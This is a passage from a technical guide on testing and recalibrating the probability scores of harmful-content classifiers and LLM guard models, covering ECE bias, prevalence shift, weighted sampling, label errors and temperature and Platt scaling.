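Because every gap counts as positive, chance differences between labels and scores add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated classifier therefore has an ECE above zero. If the scores are right, the gap in a bin is roughly normal with variance s̄_b(1 − s̄_b)/n_b, and the average size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected ECE from noise alone is therefore about

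Σ (n_b/n) · √( 2 s̄_b(1 − s̄_b) / (π n_b) ),

which is 0.018 for the five groups, half of the observed value. An ECE of 0.036 or more would still occur in only about 1% of samples if the scores were right. An ECE near 0.02 would be no evidence of miscalibration at all.

The number of bins changes both the ECE and the noise in it:

| Bins | ECE in the example | Expected if the scores were right |
|---|---|---|
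| 1 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| 2 (groups 1–3 and 4–5) | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.036 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 (one message each) | 0.228 | 0.234 |

As in the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, overestimates and underestimates cancel within a bin, so the ECE from a single bin misses nearly half of the error. Two bins that separate the overestimates from the underestimates give the same ECE as five. With one message per bin, the ECE is the average distance between label and score, and the miscalibrated classifier has a lower ECE than a calibrated one would.

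Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that binning can never increase the true calibration error and can hide almost all of an error as large as 0.49. In their example, the scores in every bin are too low for half of the cases and too high for the other half. They also measured an image classifier on 25,000 images after recalibration. Its measured root-mean-square calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Noise also raises the measured error as bins are added, so such an increase is convincing only when it exceeds what noise would produce.

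ECE can also be small when scores near a decision threshold are badly miscalibrated. Suppose a filter has a threshold of 0.5, and 100 of 10,000 messages have a score of 0.50. If 90% of those 100 messages are harmful and all other scores are calibrated, the ECE is 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.004, although the scores at the threshold are off by 40 percentage points.

### Correcting the bias

For the root-mean-square version of the error, the correction is simple. Kumar and colleagues recommend an estimator from meteorology that subtracts the estimated noise from each squared gap:

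Σ (n_b/n) · [ (ȳ_b − s̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b)/(n_b − 1) ].

In the running example, the correction lowers the sum from 0.00224 to 0.00169 and the root-mean-square error from 0.047 to 0.041. For a calibrated classifier, the corrected sum averages zero and is often negative, and an analyst should report a negative value unchanged. Kumar and colleagues show that the number of labels needed for a reliable estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to its square root with the correction. Going from one bin to 100 therefore requires 10 times as many labels with the correction, instead of 100 times as many.

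ECE itself has no such formula. Subtracting the 0.018 expected under calibration would overcorrect, because noise is as likely to shrink a large real gap as to widen it. Kumar and colleagues instead add simulated noise to the observed frequencies, measure how much the ECE rises on average, and subtract that rise. In the example, this lowers the ECE only from 0.036 to 0.034. The method undercorrects when the classifier is calibrated. By the normal approximation, it removes about two fifths of the bias, leaving an average ECE of about 0.010.

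In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) compared estimators on simulated data resembling the outputs of ten image classifiers, where they knew the true error. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width, although 15 equal-width bins are the usual choice. They also proposed a "sweep", which adds bins as long as the observed frequencies rise from each bin to the next. The sweep's average absolute bias was 0.347 (apparently in percentage points), against 0.504 for the debiased estimator, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated classifiers.

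The choice of estimator affected which recalibration method looked best. The usual ECE gave the same choice as the researchers' best estimate of the true error for 3 of the 10 classifiers, and the sweep gave the same choice for 7. The comparison somewhat favours the sweep, because the best estimate came from fitted curves that always rise, and the sweep also assumes a rising curve.

ECE is an inefficient test statistic. Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 labels, even with the sweep. In their simulation, every score was off in the same direction, and the simple test of totals would detect that fault 80% of the time with about 3,900 labels.

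*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias in estimating ECE by splitting the labeled data. The analyst uses one part to learn whether the scores in each region are too low or too high. On the other part, the analyst averages label minus score where the scores seemed too low, and score minus label where they seemed too high. A wrong guess about the direction lowers the estimate, and the estimate averages zero for a calibrated classifier. The method therefore tends to understate the error when labels are few.

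### Confidence in the predicted class

Many published ECE values are based on the classifier's *confidence*, the probability it gives to whichever class it predicts, rather than on the probability of "harmful". They compare confidence with accuracy. A message with a score of 0.3, for example, is predicted to be "harmless" with a confidence of 0.7.

The ECE for "harmful" and the ECE for confidence can differ for the same classifier. Suppose 500 messages have a score of 0.3 and 40% of them are harmful, while another 500 have a score of 0.7 and 80% of them are harmful. Every score is 10 percentage points too low, so the ECE for "harmful" is 0.10. The classifier predicts "not harmful" for the first set and "harmful" for the second, with a confidence of 0.7 in both cases. It is right about 60% of the first set and 80% of the second, which makes 70% overall, so the ECE for confidence is 0. An operator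 who took this to mean that the scores were calibrated could add them up and expect 500 harmful messages, when there are 600.

Apart from sampling noise and the choice of bins, if the probability of "harmful" is calibrated, then so is the confidence. The confidence can be calibrated even when the probability is not, because errors at scores of 0.3 and 0.7 can cancel when both count as a confidence of 0.7. A moderation team that uses the score as a probability of harm should therefore measure the calibration of that probability, and a reader comparing published values should check whether each study used the probability or the confidence.

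### Splitting the Brier score and log loss

A classifier that gives every message the base rate has an ECE of zero but no ability to rank, so ECE alone is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers. The Brier score and log loss reward both calibration and discrimination, and CORP splits either of them into three parts:

mean loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

*Uncertainty* is the loss from predicting the overall share of positives for every case. *Miscalibration* is how much the loss would fall if the isotonic curve's values replaced the scores. *Discrimination* is how much lower the loss is with those recalibrated scores than with the overall share. With this choice of curve, neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

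In the running example, the observed shares rise from group to group, so the isotonic curve on the group means simply returns those shares.

| Loss | Mean | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.1112 | 0.0022 | 0.0649 | 0.1738 |
| Log loss | 0.3511 | 0.0065 | 0.1873 | 0.5319 |

For the Brier score, miscalibration is the average squared gap, the same 0.00224 as before. This is only 2% of the Brier score, so two classifiers can have nearly equal Brier scores and very different calibration. For log loss, multiplying the miscalibration by 2n gives 13.0, the likelihood-ratio statistic for comparing the scores with the five observed shares (p = 0.024 on 5 degrees of freedom).

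In rain forecasts for Niamey, a leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. Splitting the score gives a miscalibration of 0.066 and a discrimination of 0.044. A purely statistical forecast scored 0.206, with a miscalibration of 0.017 and a discrimination of 0.056. The weather model was better at ranking days by their chance of rain than two of its three rivals, even though both had better Brier scores, so recalibration could have made it useful.

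Miscalibration in this sense has the same upward bias as ECE. With 86 forecasts in five bins and rain on roughly half of the days, a calibrated forecast would have a measured miscalibration of about 0.014 on average. The weather model's 0.066 is well above that, while the statistical forecast's 0.017 could easily be noise.

### Curves or tests

Clinical-prediction methodologists such as Van Calster and colleagues advise against the Hosmer-Lemeshow test because its groups are arbitrary, its power is low, and its p-value shows neither the type nor the extent of miscalibration. They prefer a calibration curve with the intercept and slope. Their later guidance reviews 32 performance measures, and none of the four items it calls essential is a goodness-of-fit test. *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, a study of models for brain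 injury, adds that readers can compare intercepts and slopes between validation studies.

Much of this criticism concerns one test. Cox's test uses the same intercept and slope, and checking whether a 95% interval for the slope excludes 1 is itself a test at the 5% level.

The case for testing is that people see patterns in noise. Ebrahim and El-Kotory, for example, took the wave in the birth-weight curve for real signal. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan credit Bröcker and Smith with showing that a diagram needs bands so that readers can separate real departures from chance. Ebrahim concludes in his thesis that neither formal tests nor plots are enough alone.

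Recent medical papers use each tool to excuse a poor result from the other. *Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain* reports a Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value of 0.765 on validation data and claims "excellent calibration accuracy". The calibration slope was 0.76, with an interval from 0.51 to 1.02. This interval is compatible with both good calibration and scores that are far too extreme.

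*Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification* describes its model of kidney injury in sepsis as adequately calibrated because the curve showed "acceptable visual agreement", although the validation p-value was 0.0024. The paper argues that minor deviations can be significant even in cohorts of moderate size. But a deviation with such a low p-value is unlikely to be minor, since tests on moderate samples usually miss small errors.

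*Validation of the UB‐ROSC Score for Predicting OHCA Survival in Chiayi City* usefully reports both a Hosmer-Lemeshow test and the calibration intercept and slope. The score predicts whether a patient's circulation returns after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. In the Taiwanese data, the intercept was 0.71 (interval 0.36 to 1.05), so the odds of recovery were about twice as high as predicted. The slope was 0.90 (0.62 to 1.18), and the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic was 28.6. The authors used 8 degrees of freedom, but a model that was not refitted to the data needs 10. This correction raises the p-value from 0.0004 to about 0.0014, and the test still rejects good calibration. The intercept and slope show that the main fault is the overall level of the predictions, and local recalibration is the remedy.

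### A combined calibration report

None of these papers sets an acceptable level of miscalibration in advance. If the operator fixes a tolerance before seeing the labels, the classifier passes when the interval lies wholly inside the tolerance and fails when it lies wholly outside. If the interval crosses the boundary, the result is inconclusive.

Suppose the operator in the running example accepts errors of up to 5 percentage points, both overall and in the top fifth of messages, and a slope between 0.80 and 1.25. The report would then contain a CORP diagram with bands, a histogram and this table:

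| Item | Result (95% interval) | Tolerance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox's joint test | p = 0.004 | none | Calibration rejected |
| Observed minus expected share, all messages | +2.0 points (−0.05 to +4.05) | ±5 points | Pass |
| Observed minus expected share, top fifth | +9.0 points (+2.3 to +15.0) | ±5 points | Unsettled |
| Calibration slope | 1.22 (1.06 to 1.38) | 0.80 to 1.25 | Unsettled |
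| ECE, five groups | 0.036 (0.018 expected from noise) | none | Description only |

The test shows that the scores are miscalibrated, and the intervals show that their overall level is accurate enough for estimating the volume of harmful material. The best estimate is that the high scores are outside the tolerance, but this remains uncertain. If the gap in the top fifth stayed at 9 points, the operator would need about 550 labels from that group, instead of 200, for the whole interval to lie above 5 points.

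## Choosing and labelling the test sample

A calibration result applies only to the population that the test messages came from, and its reliability depends on the accuracy of their labels. Public benchmarks often differ from live traffic in both population and label accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combines seven benchmarks of harmful content, with about 200 items from each. Roughly half of the items are harmful, so a classifier cannot do well by flagging everything, but harmful messages are far rarer on most services.

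The tester also has to decide what counts as one case. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to posts that violate its rules, rather than the share of posts that violate them. A classifier can be calibrated over posts but not over views if its worst errors are on popular posts.

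### When harmful messages are rarer

Suppose a score of 0.90 is right on a benchmark where half of the messages are harmful, so nine harmful messages get that score for every harmless one. On a service where 1% of messages are harmful, there are 99 harmless messages for every harmful one, compared with one on the benchmark. If the messages within each class are otherwise like those on the benchmark, 99 harmless messages now get that score for every nine harmful ones. The right score is therefore 9/108, or about 0.083.

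Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the general correction. With π for the old prevalence and π′ for the new one, it is

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

| Score, right at 50% harmful | Right score at 10% | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
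| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The correction shifts every logit by the same amount, so it changes the calibration intercept but not the slope or the ranking.

The correction assumes that the mix of messages within each class stays the same. Benchmarks often violate this assumption. One of Hu's sources, XSTest, contains harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, while most harmless messages on a real service look harmless. Harmless messages on the service therefore get high scores less often than the formula assumes, and the corrected scores are too low. In the earlier coronary example, the correction would have multiplied every patient's odds by 1.75, although the scores were already too high.

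A tester with some labels from the new population can check the assumption directly. Harmful messages should have the same distribution of scores in both populations, and so should harmless ones. If the calibration slope was 1 on the old data and is clearly different on the new data, that is another sign that the assumption fails, because a change in prevalence alone cannot alter the slope. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* handles one kind of failure by dividing each class into subclasses and letting their proportions change.

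The mix of inputs can also change while the probability of harm for each input stays the same, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls covariate shift. A correctly specified classifier stays calibrated under such a shift, but one that is only calibrated on the original mix may not. In the earlier toy example, if kind B becomes three times as common as kind C, only 35% of the messages with a score of 0.40 are harmful.

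When the new prevalence is unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases. They correct the scores using a first guess, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate settles. In their test with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes, the average estimate was 21.4% when 20% of the test cases were positive, but 14.7% when 10% were. The second error would inflate every case's odds by about 55%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method needs a fully calibrated classifier to find the true prevalence. It therefore cannot supply the prevalence for a test of calibration. A labelled random sample is safer.

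### Sampling more heavily at high scores

If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 harmful ones. A tester can instead sample high-scoring messages more heavily and weight each label by the inverse of the message's sampling probability. Suppose a service has a million messages in three score bands, and the tester labels 1,000 from each band.

| Band | Messages | Mean score | Labels in a random sample of 3,000 | Labels in the banded sample | Weight of each label |
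|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900,000 | 0.001 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 0.04 | 270 | 1,000 | 90 |
| High | 10,000 | 0.55 | 30 | 1,000 | 10 |

If the scores are right, the standard error of the observed share in the high band falls from 9 percentage points to 1.6, and that of the overall prevalence falls from 0.18 points to 0.11. But each harmful message in the low band now stands for 900 messages, so a single wrong label there adds 0.09 points to an estimated prevalence of about 1%.

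If the sampling probability depends only on the score, a calibrated classifier is still calibrated within the sample, so the unweighted tests for frozen classifiers remain valid. Weights are still needed to estimate figures for the whole traffic, such as prevalence, ECE or the Brier score. The tests also need weights if the sampling used other information, such as user reports, because a reported message is more likely to be harmful than an unreported one with the same score.

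With w_i for the inverse of the sampling probability, the general test statistic for frozen classifiers becomes

Z = Σ w_i h(s_i)(y_i − s_i) / √( Σ w_i² h(s_i)² (y_i − s_i)² ).

The denominator uses the observed errors because s(1 − s) may not be the right variance in such a sample. It also uses squared weights, so software that treats a weight of 900 as 900 separate labels makes the standard error far too small. A Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic computed from weighted counts has the same problem and no longer follows its usual chi-square distribution.

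Pinterest samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that every post has some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score raised the share of violating posts in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11. In their simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the risk score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few posts with tiny sampling probabilities got very large weights.

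Kish's *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common check for extreme weights, but it can mislead when a case's chance of being sampled depends on its score. The 3,000 labels in the table have an effective sample size of 1,222, yet they estimate prevalence about as precisely as 8,700 random labels would. When Dobi and colleagues simulated a risk score that had become much less accurate, the effective sample size hardly changed, but the confidence interval widened by 63%. They therefore also monitor the number of positives.

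### How many labels rare harms require

The next table shows how many labels a tester needs from a band of scores near 0.01, using the normal approximation.

| Aim | Labels from the band |
|---|---|
| Estimate the rate to within 0.5 points (95% interval) | 1,500 |
| Estimate it to within 0.2 points | 9,500 |
| Detect a true rate of 2% with 80% power | 1,000 |
| Detect a true rate of 1.25% with 80% power | 13,300 |

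If the band contains 5% of the traffic, a tester who samples all messages at random needs 20 times as many labels.

A filter's *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages it flags. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, a tester needs about 15,400 randomly chosen harmless messages. If the filter flags none of 3,000 such messages, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. But a filter with a true rate of 0.05% would flag none of the 3,000 only 22% of the time.

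Estimating the false-positive rate takes far fewer labels if the sample is drawn from the flagged messages, because the operator already knows how many there are. Suppose the filter flags 0.6% of the traffic and one in six flagged messages is harmless, which makes the false-positive rate about 0.1%. Labelling 500 flagged messages then estimates that rate to within 0.02 percentage points. A random sample of harmless messages would need to contain about 96,000 messages to give the same precision. Sampling flagged messages doesn't help to estimate how many harmful messages the filter misses, because those are scattered among the unflagged 99.4%.

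### Errors in the labels

Suppose reviewers miss 5% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages are harmful, the share they report is

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0293, or 2.9%.

A classifier that correctly gives these messages a score of 0.01 therefore appears to underpredict threefold. The effect is different at higher scores:

| True rate of harm | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
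|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the reviewers report | 2.9% | 11.3% | 48.5% | 85.7% |

Label errors can make correct scores look too low below about 0.29 and too high above it. Scores that are too extreme usually show the same pattern, so label errors alone can push the calibration slope below 1. Collecting more labels of the same quality only makes the test more likely to reject correct scores.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct each label before comparing it with the score. If reviewers flag a share a of harmless messages and a share b of harmful ones, and A is the reviewer's label (1 or 0), the corrected label is

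(A − a)/(b − a).

With a = 0.02 and b = 0.95, a "harmful" label becomes 1.054 and a "harmless" one becomes −0.022. In the example, the corrected labels average 0.01, the true rate. The same correction applied to an overall rate is called the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Hanada and Futami average the corrected labels within bins to get an ECE that accounts for label error.

For rare harms, small errors in a, the share of harmless messages that reviewers label harmful, matter a great deal. If a tester estimates a as 2% from 500 harmless messages, that estimate alone makes the corrected prevalence uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the 1% being measured. Having experts recheck every message that reviewers labelled harmful is often better. Among 10,000 messages, reviewers would label 293 harmful, of which 198 are harmless. Correcting those leaves 95 harmful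 messages, close to the true 100.

The correction also assumes that the error rates do not depend on the score. This is doubtful in content moderation, because borderline messages tend to get middling scores and are also the hardest to label. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for models that process images and text, notes that random label swaps could only shrink the gap it measures, but errors that depend on the score could widen it.

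Hanada and Futami show that two reviewers can be enough to estimate the error rates without expert labels. The tester splits the messages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group with different prevalence, then compares how often each reviewer flags a message with how often both flag the same one. The method requires the reviewers' errors to be independent given the true label, so it fails if both misread the same slang.

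*LWCal* (2026), a recalibration method, gives less weight to labels that contradict the classifier's score. A tester should not do this, because those labels may be evidence that the scores are wrong.

### When reviewers disagree

Annotators can disagree substantially about harmful content. In *DisaBench* (2026), which studies disability-related harms, annotators disagreed on 27.2% of 525 prompt-response pairs. Their average kappa was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

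Some of this disagreement is error that better reviewers could avoid. *ExpGuard* (2026), a moderation benchmark for specialised fields, uses domain experts to check its labels because other annotators often struggle with technical terms. Other disagreements are about what counts as harmful. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studies slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed and treats differences between annotators as real differences between communities. Such messages may have no single true label.

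The operator then has to define what the score should predict. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 40% chance of calling a certain message harmful. A score of 0.40 is right if the label comes from one reviewer, but a majority of three reviewers will call the message harmful only 35% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel almost never will. A classifier trained on labels from individual reviewers can therefore seem miscalibrated when tested against majority labels. The test should use the same number of reviewers, and the same rule for combining their labels, as the intended use.

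Differences in policy have a similar effect. One benchmark in Hu's collection has labels for immoral actions, and another has labels for toxic statements about groups. Hu excludes statements with the middle toxicity rating from the second benchmark, so the test does little to measure performance on borderline cases. ShieldGemma, a guard model in the study, has a policy that covers only four types of harm. It missed most of the harms in a benchmark with fourteen categories, and many of those misses may reflect the difference in policy. Reviewers should label the test sample under the policy that the classifier is meant to apply.

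### Language models as labellers

Language models can label far more messages than people can, but they also disagree with one another. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of the samples in BeaverTails, a safety data set.

Hu obtained better agreement when two language models relabelled 150 balanced items under the released policy, with kappas of 0.89 and 0.87 against the benchmark labels. On balanced data, a kappa of 0.89 means disagreement on about 8 of the 150 items. If half of those were harmless items that the model flagged, its false-positive rate would be about 5%. On traffic with 1% harmful messages, it would produce about five false alarms for every harmful message. High agreement on a balanced benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model can label rare harms.

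Dobi and colleagues compared language models with a single human reviewer, judging both against labels settled by policy experts. Across two policy areas, the models' recall (the share of violating posts they found) ranged from 14 points below the reviewer's to 8 points above it. A majority vote of three language-model labels came within 2 points of the reviewer on F1, a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from the classifiers that enforce its rules. A test could miss errors that the labeller and the classifier share.

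Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to language-model labels. Their confidence interval also allows for uncertainty in the estimated error rates. In one of their examples, where the model's error rates are 30% and 10%, it takes about 200 human-labelled cases to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval of that width may be precise enough for reporting a chatbot's accuracy, but it is too wide for measuring a harm with a prevalence of 1%.

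*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of model labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that, for the rate of harm in a score band, becomes

estimate = λ × (model's rate in the large set) + (experts' rate − λ × model's rate, both in the small set).

The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. The best λ depends on how closely the two sets of labels agree.

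Suppose a band has scores near 0.10, and experts and a language model both label 500 of its messages. The experts call 50 harmful and the model 70, with 45 in common. The model alone labels another 10,000 and calls 14.5% of them harmful. Testing the scores against those labels would reject calibration by about 15 standard deviations. With λ = 0.6, the combined estimate is

0.6 × 14.5% + (10.0% − 0.6 × 14.0%) = 10.3%,

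which is consistent with the scores. Its standard error is 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for the expert labels alone, so the model's labels make 500 expert labels worth about 1,000.

Prediction-powered inference does not require the model's error rates to be the same at every score, but the expert-labelled messages must represent the same population as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that the method can be biased when they do not. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows prevalence to differ between the expert-labelled messages and the rest, provided the model's error rates are the same in both groups. Prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice when the tester can draw the expert-labelled messages at random from the test sample.

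### Cases that are not separate evidence

All the standard errors so far assume that the cases are independent. Turns of one conversation, variants of one prompt and near-copies of one spam message are not, because a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others in the same way. If each source contributes m cases and the errors of two cases from the same source have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a total grows by a factor of

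1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Suppose the 1,000 messages in the running example came from 100 conversations of ten turns each, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 3.7, so the 1,000 labels contain about as much information as 270 independent ones. An ordinary 5% test of the totals would reject a calibrated classifier 31% of the time. If the same factor applies to both parts of Cox's joint test, its statistic falls from 11.1 to 3.0 and its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.22.

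To allow for this in a weighted-sum test, the tester first adds up the terms h(s_i)(y_i − s_i) within each source, then squares those subtotals and adds the squares to estimate the variance. For other statistics, such as the calibration slope, the tester can use a *group bootstrap*:

1. Draw whole sources at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample.
2. Keep all the cases from each source drawn, and compute the statistic.
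3. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*What Does a Safety Label Measure?* uses intervals of this kind, with 10,000 draws. Both methods need at least several dozen sources. If one spam campaign supplies half of the sample, neither method can make up for the missing variety. Some earlier tests use the scores to simulate labels independently, which also understates the variation when cases are dependent.

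Variants can also share a wrong label. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that errors in source data sets reappeared in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants. A tester who builds 50 variants from one mislabelled prompt has 50 wrong labels, so the tester should keep those variants together when resampling.

Dobi and colleagues warn that changes in content, policy or labelling can also make errors on neighbouring days similar. If the correlation is 0.5 between consecutive days and halves with each further day, the variance of a seven-day average is 2.4 times what it would be with independent days. An alarm threshold that assumes independent days would therefore set off the alarm too often.

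## Recalibrating harmful-content classifiers, and what studies of guard models found

An operator can use a labelled sample of messages to recalibrate a classifier's scores as well as to test them. Guard models are obvious candidates for recalibration because their scores come from a language model's word predictions.

### How a guard model produces a score

A guard model reads a prompt, or a prompt with its response, and generates a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". To do so, it first computes a number z, also called a logit, for every token (word or word fragment) it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, turn the numbers for the two verdict tokens into a score:

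s = exp(z_unsafe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)].

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.60, "safe" 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.20, the score is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The score's logit is z_unsafe − z_safe, so recalibration can work directly on that difference.

This calculation requires the token probabilities, which some commercial services hide. For GPT-5.4 mini, Hu could record only the confidence the model stated in words.

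Some guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, so the verdict's probability depends on that reasoning. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, regenerated one such guard's reasoning and found that only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. Averaging the verdicts over many runs would therefore give most messages a score near 0 or 1, regardless of how often the guard is right.

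### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

*Temperature scaling* divides the logit of every score by one number T, the temperature:

logit(s′) = logit(s) / T.

A temperature above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The operator chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases. No score crosses 0.5, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still blocks the same messages.

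*Platt scaling* adds an intercept:

logit(s′) = a + b · logit(s).

This is the same regression as in Cox's test, but here the fitted line is used to calculate new scores. In the running example, a is 0.37 and b is 1.22, so a score of 0.60 becomes 0.70 and a score of 0.25 becomes 0.275. Messages that scored between about 0.42 and 0.5 now score above 0.5, so they cross a threshold fixed at 0.5.

The best temperature for the running example is 0.93. The table compares the results with those of batch calibration, a method explained later in this section that needs no labels.

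| Original score | Observed share | Temperature | Platt | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.012 | 0.074 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.170 |
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.302 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.234 | 0.275 | 0.565 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.608 | 0.704 | 0.854 |
| Harmful messages in total | 224 | 196 | 224 | 393 |

Temperature scaling makes the overall level worse. The original scores add up to 204 harmful messages, which is already too few, and the rescaled scores add up to 196. The scores need to be more extreme, but without an intercept, making them more extreme pushes every score below 0.5 further down, including the 0.25 that should have gone up. The deviance falls by only about 1.5, compared with 11.7 for Platt scaling.

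*Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026), a study of recalibration methods, follows a common convention and applies Platt's formula to the score itself instead of its logit. No choice of the parameters a and b then leaves the scores unchanged, so this version distorts a classifier that was already calibrated.

### Isotonic regression and the cost of flexibility

Isotonic regression, which draws the curve in a CORP diagram, can also replace the scores. Among all curves g that never fall, it chooses the one that minimises

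Σ (y_i − g(s_i))².

Isotonic regression can correct bends in the calibration curve that Platt scaling cannot. Where its fitted curve is flat, it gives equal scores to messages that the classifier had ranked, which is a drawback if reviewers start with the highest scores and work down. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with a positive slope both preserve the ranking.

The curve is also least reliable at its ends. If 80% of the highest-scoring messages are harmful, the top ten in the recalibration sample will all be harmful about 11% of the time, and the curve will then give every later message in that range a score of 1. Clipping the curve, as with extreme scores in the log-loss test, avoids this.

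A standard large-sample approximation is that fitting k parameters to n labels adds about k/(2n) to the expected log loss on new cases. Platt scaling has two parameters, so fitting it adds about 0.010 per message with 100 labels and 0.001 with 1,000. In the running example, the error that Platt scaling can repair adds about 0.005 per message, so Platt scaling reduces expected loss only with more than about 200 labels. Estimating five shares separately would require about 600. A badly miscalibrated guard can benefit from far fewer labels because there is more error to repair.

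Recalibration cannot separate kinds B and C in the toy example because they share a score. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) therefore compares the benefit of recalibrating hate-speech classifiers with the further benefit of fine-tuning them, which can change how a model treats individual texts.

### Methods that need no labels

*Contextual calibration* runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, and treats its score s₀ as a bias to remove. *Batch calibration* does the same with s̄, the average score over a batch of unlabelled cases. For two classes, both methods reduce to a shift of the logit:

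logit(s′) = logit(s) − logit(s₀), or logit(s′) = logit(s) − logit(s̄).

Neither method can change the spread of the logits, and both rest on doubtful assumptions. Contextual calibration assumes that a blank message should score 0.5, but a blank message is harmless. WildGuard, an open guard model, gives a blank prompt a score of 0.005, which seems about right. Treating that low score as bias and correcting for it would raise another message's score from 0.02 to 0.80.

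Batch calibration adjusts scores so that a message with an average score gets 0.5. In the running example, the average score is 0.204, and the corrected scores predict 393 harmful messages when only 224 were observed. On a service where 1% of messages are harmful, the overestimate would usually be far worse.

### Three separate sets of labels

Recalibration needs three sets of cases: one to train the classifier, one to fit the recalibration function and one to test the result. Because the recalibration function is fitted to the second set, the classifier's performance on that set is a poor guide to how it will perform on new messages.

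In the running example, Platt scaling lowers the five-group ECE from 0.036 to 0.010 and isotonic regression lowers it to exactly 0, when both are measured on the labels used for fitting. Both values are below 0.017, the ECE that perfectly calibrated scores would have from noise alone. If the observed shares were the true rates, the isotonic scores would have an ECE of about 0.024 on another 1,000 messages.

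An operator who tries several recalibration methods and keeps the one with the best test result has used the test labels for fitting too. The operator can avoid this by comparing the methods within the recalibration set.

*Cross-fitting* makes better use of scarce labels. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a study of forecasts about research results, splits the cases into two random halves. It fits Platt scaling on each half and applies it to the other, so no case's label affects its own recalibrated score. This uses every label for both fitting and evaluation, but the result describes two slightly different functions, whereas an operator would deploy only one.

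### Nine guards on public benchmarks

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guard models on twelve benchmarks. Six of the guards classify both prompts and responses, and three classify only responses. The table gives average ECE over seven prompt benchmarks and four response benchmarks, before and after each repair. (The twelfth benchmark contains adversarial prompts, on which calibration was generally weaker.)

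| Guard | Prompts: original | Temp. | Context. | Batch | Responses: original | Temp. | Context. | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.263 | 0.258 | 0.291 | 0.227 | 0.194 | 0.191 | 0.205 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 0.302 | 0.236 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.213 | 0.240 | 0.220 | 0.306 | 0.237 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.227 | 0.228 | 0.217 | 0.295 | 0.261 | 0.242 | 0.190 | 0.233 |
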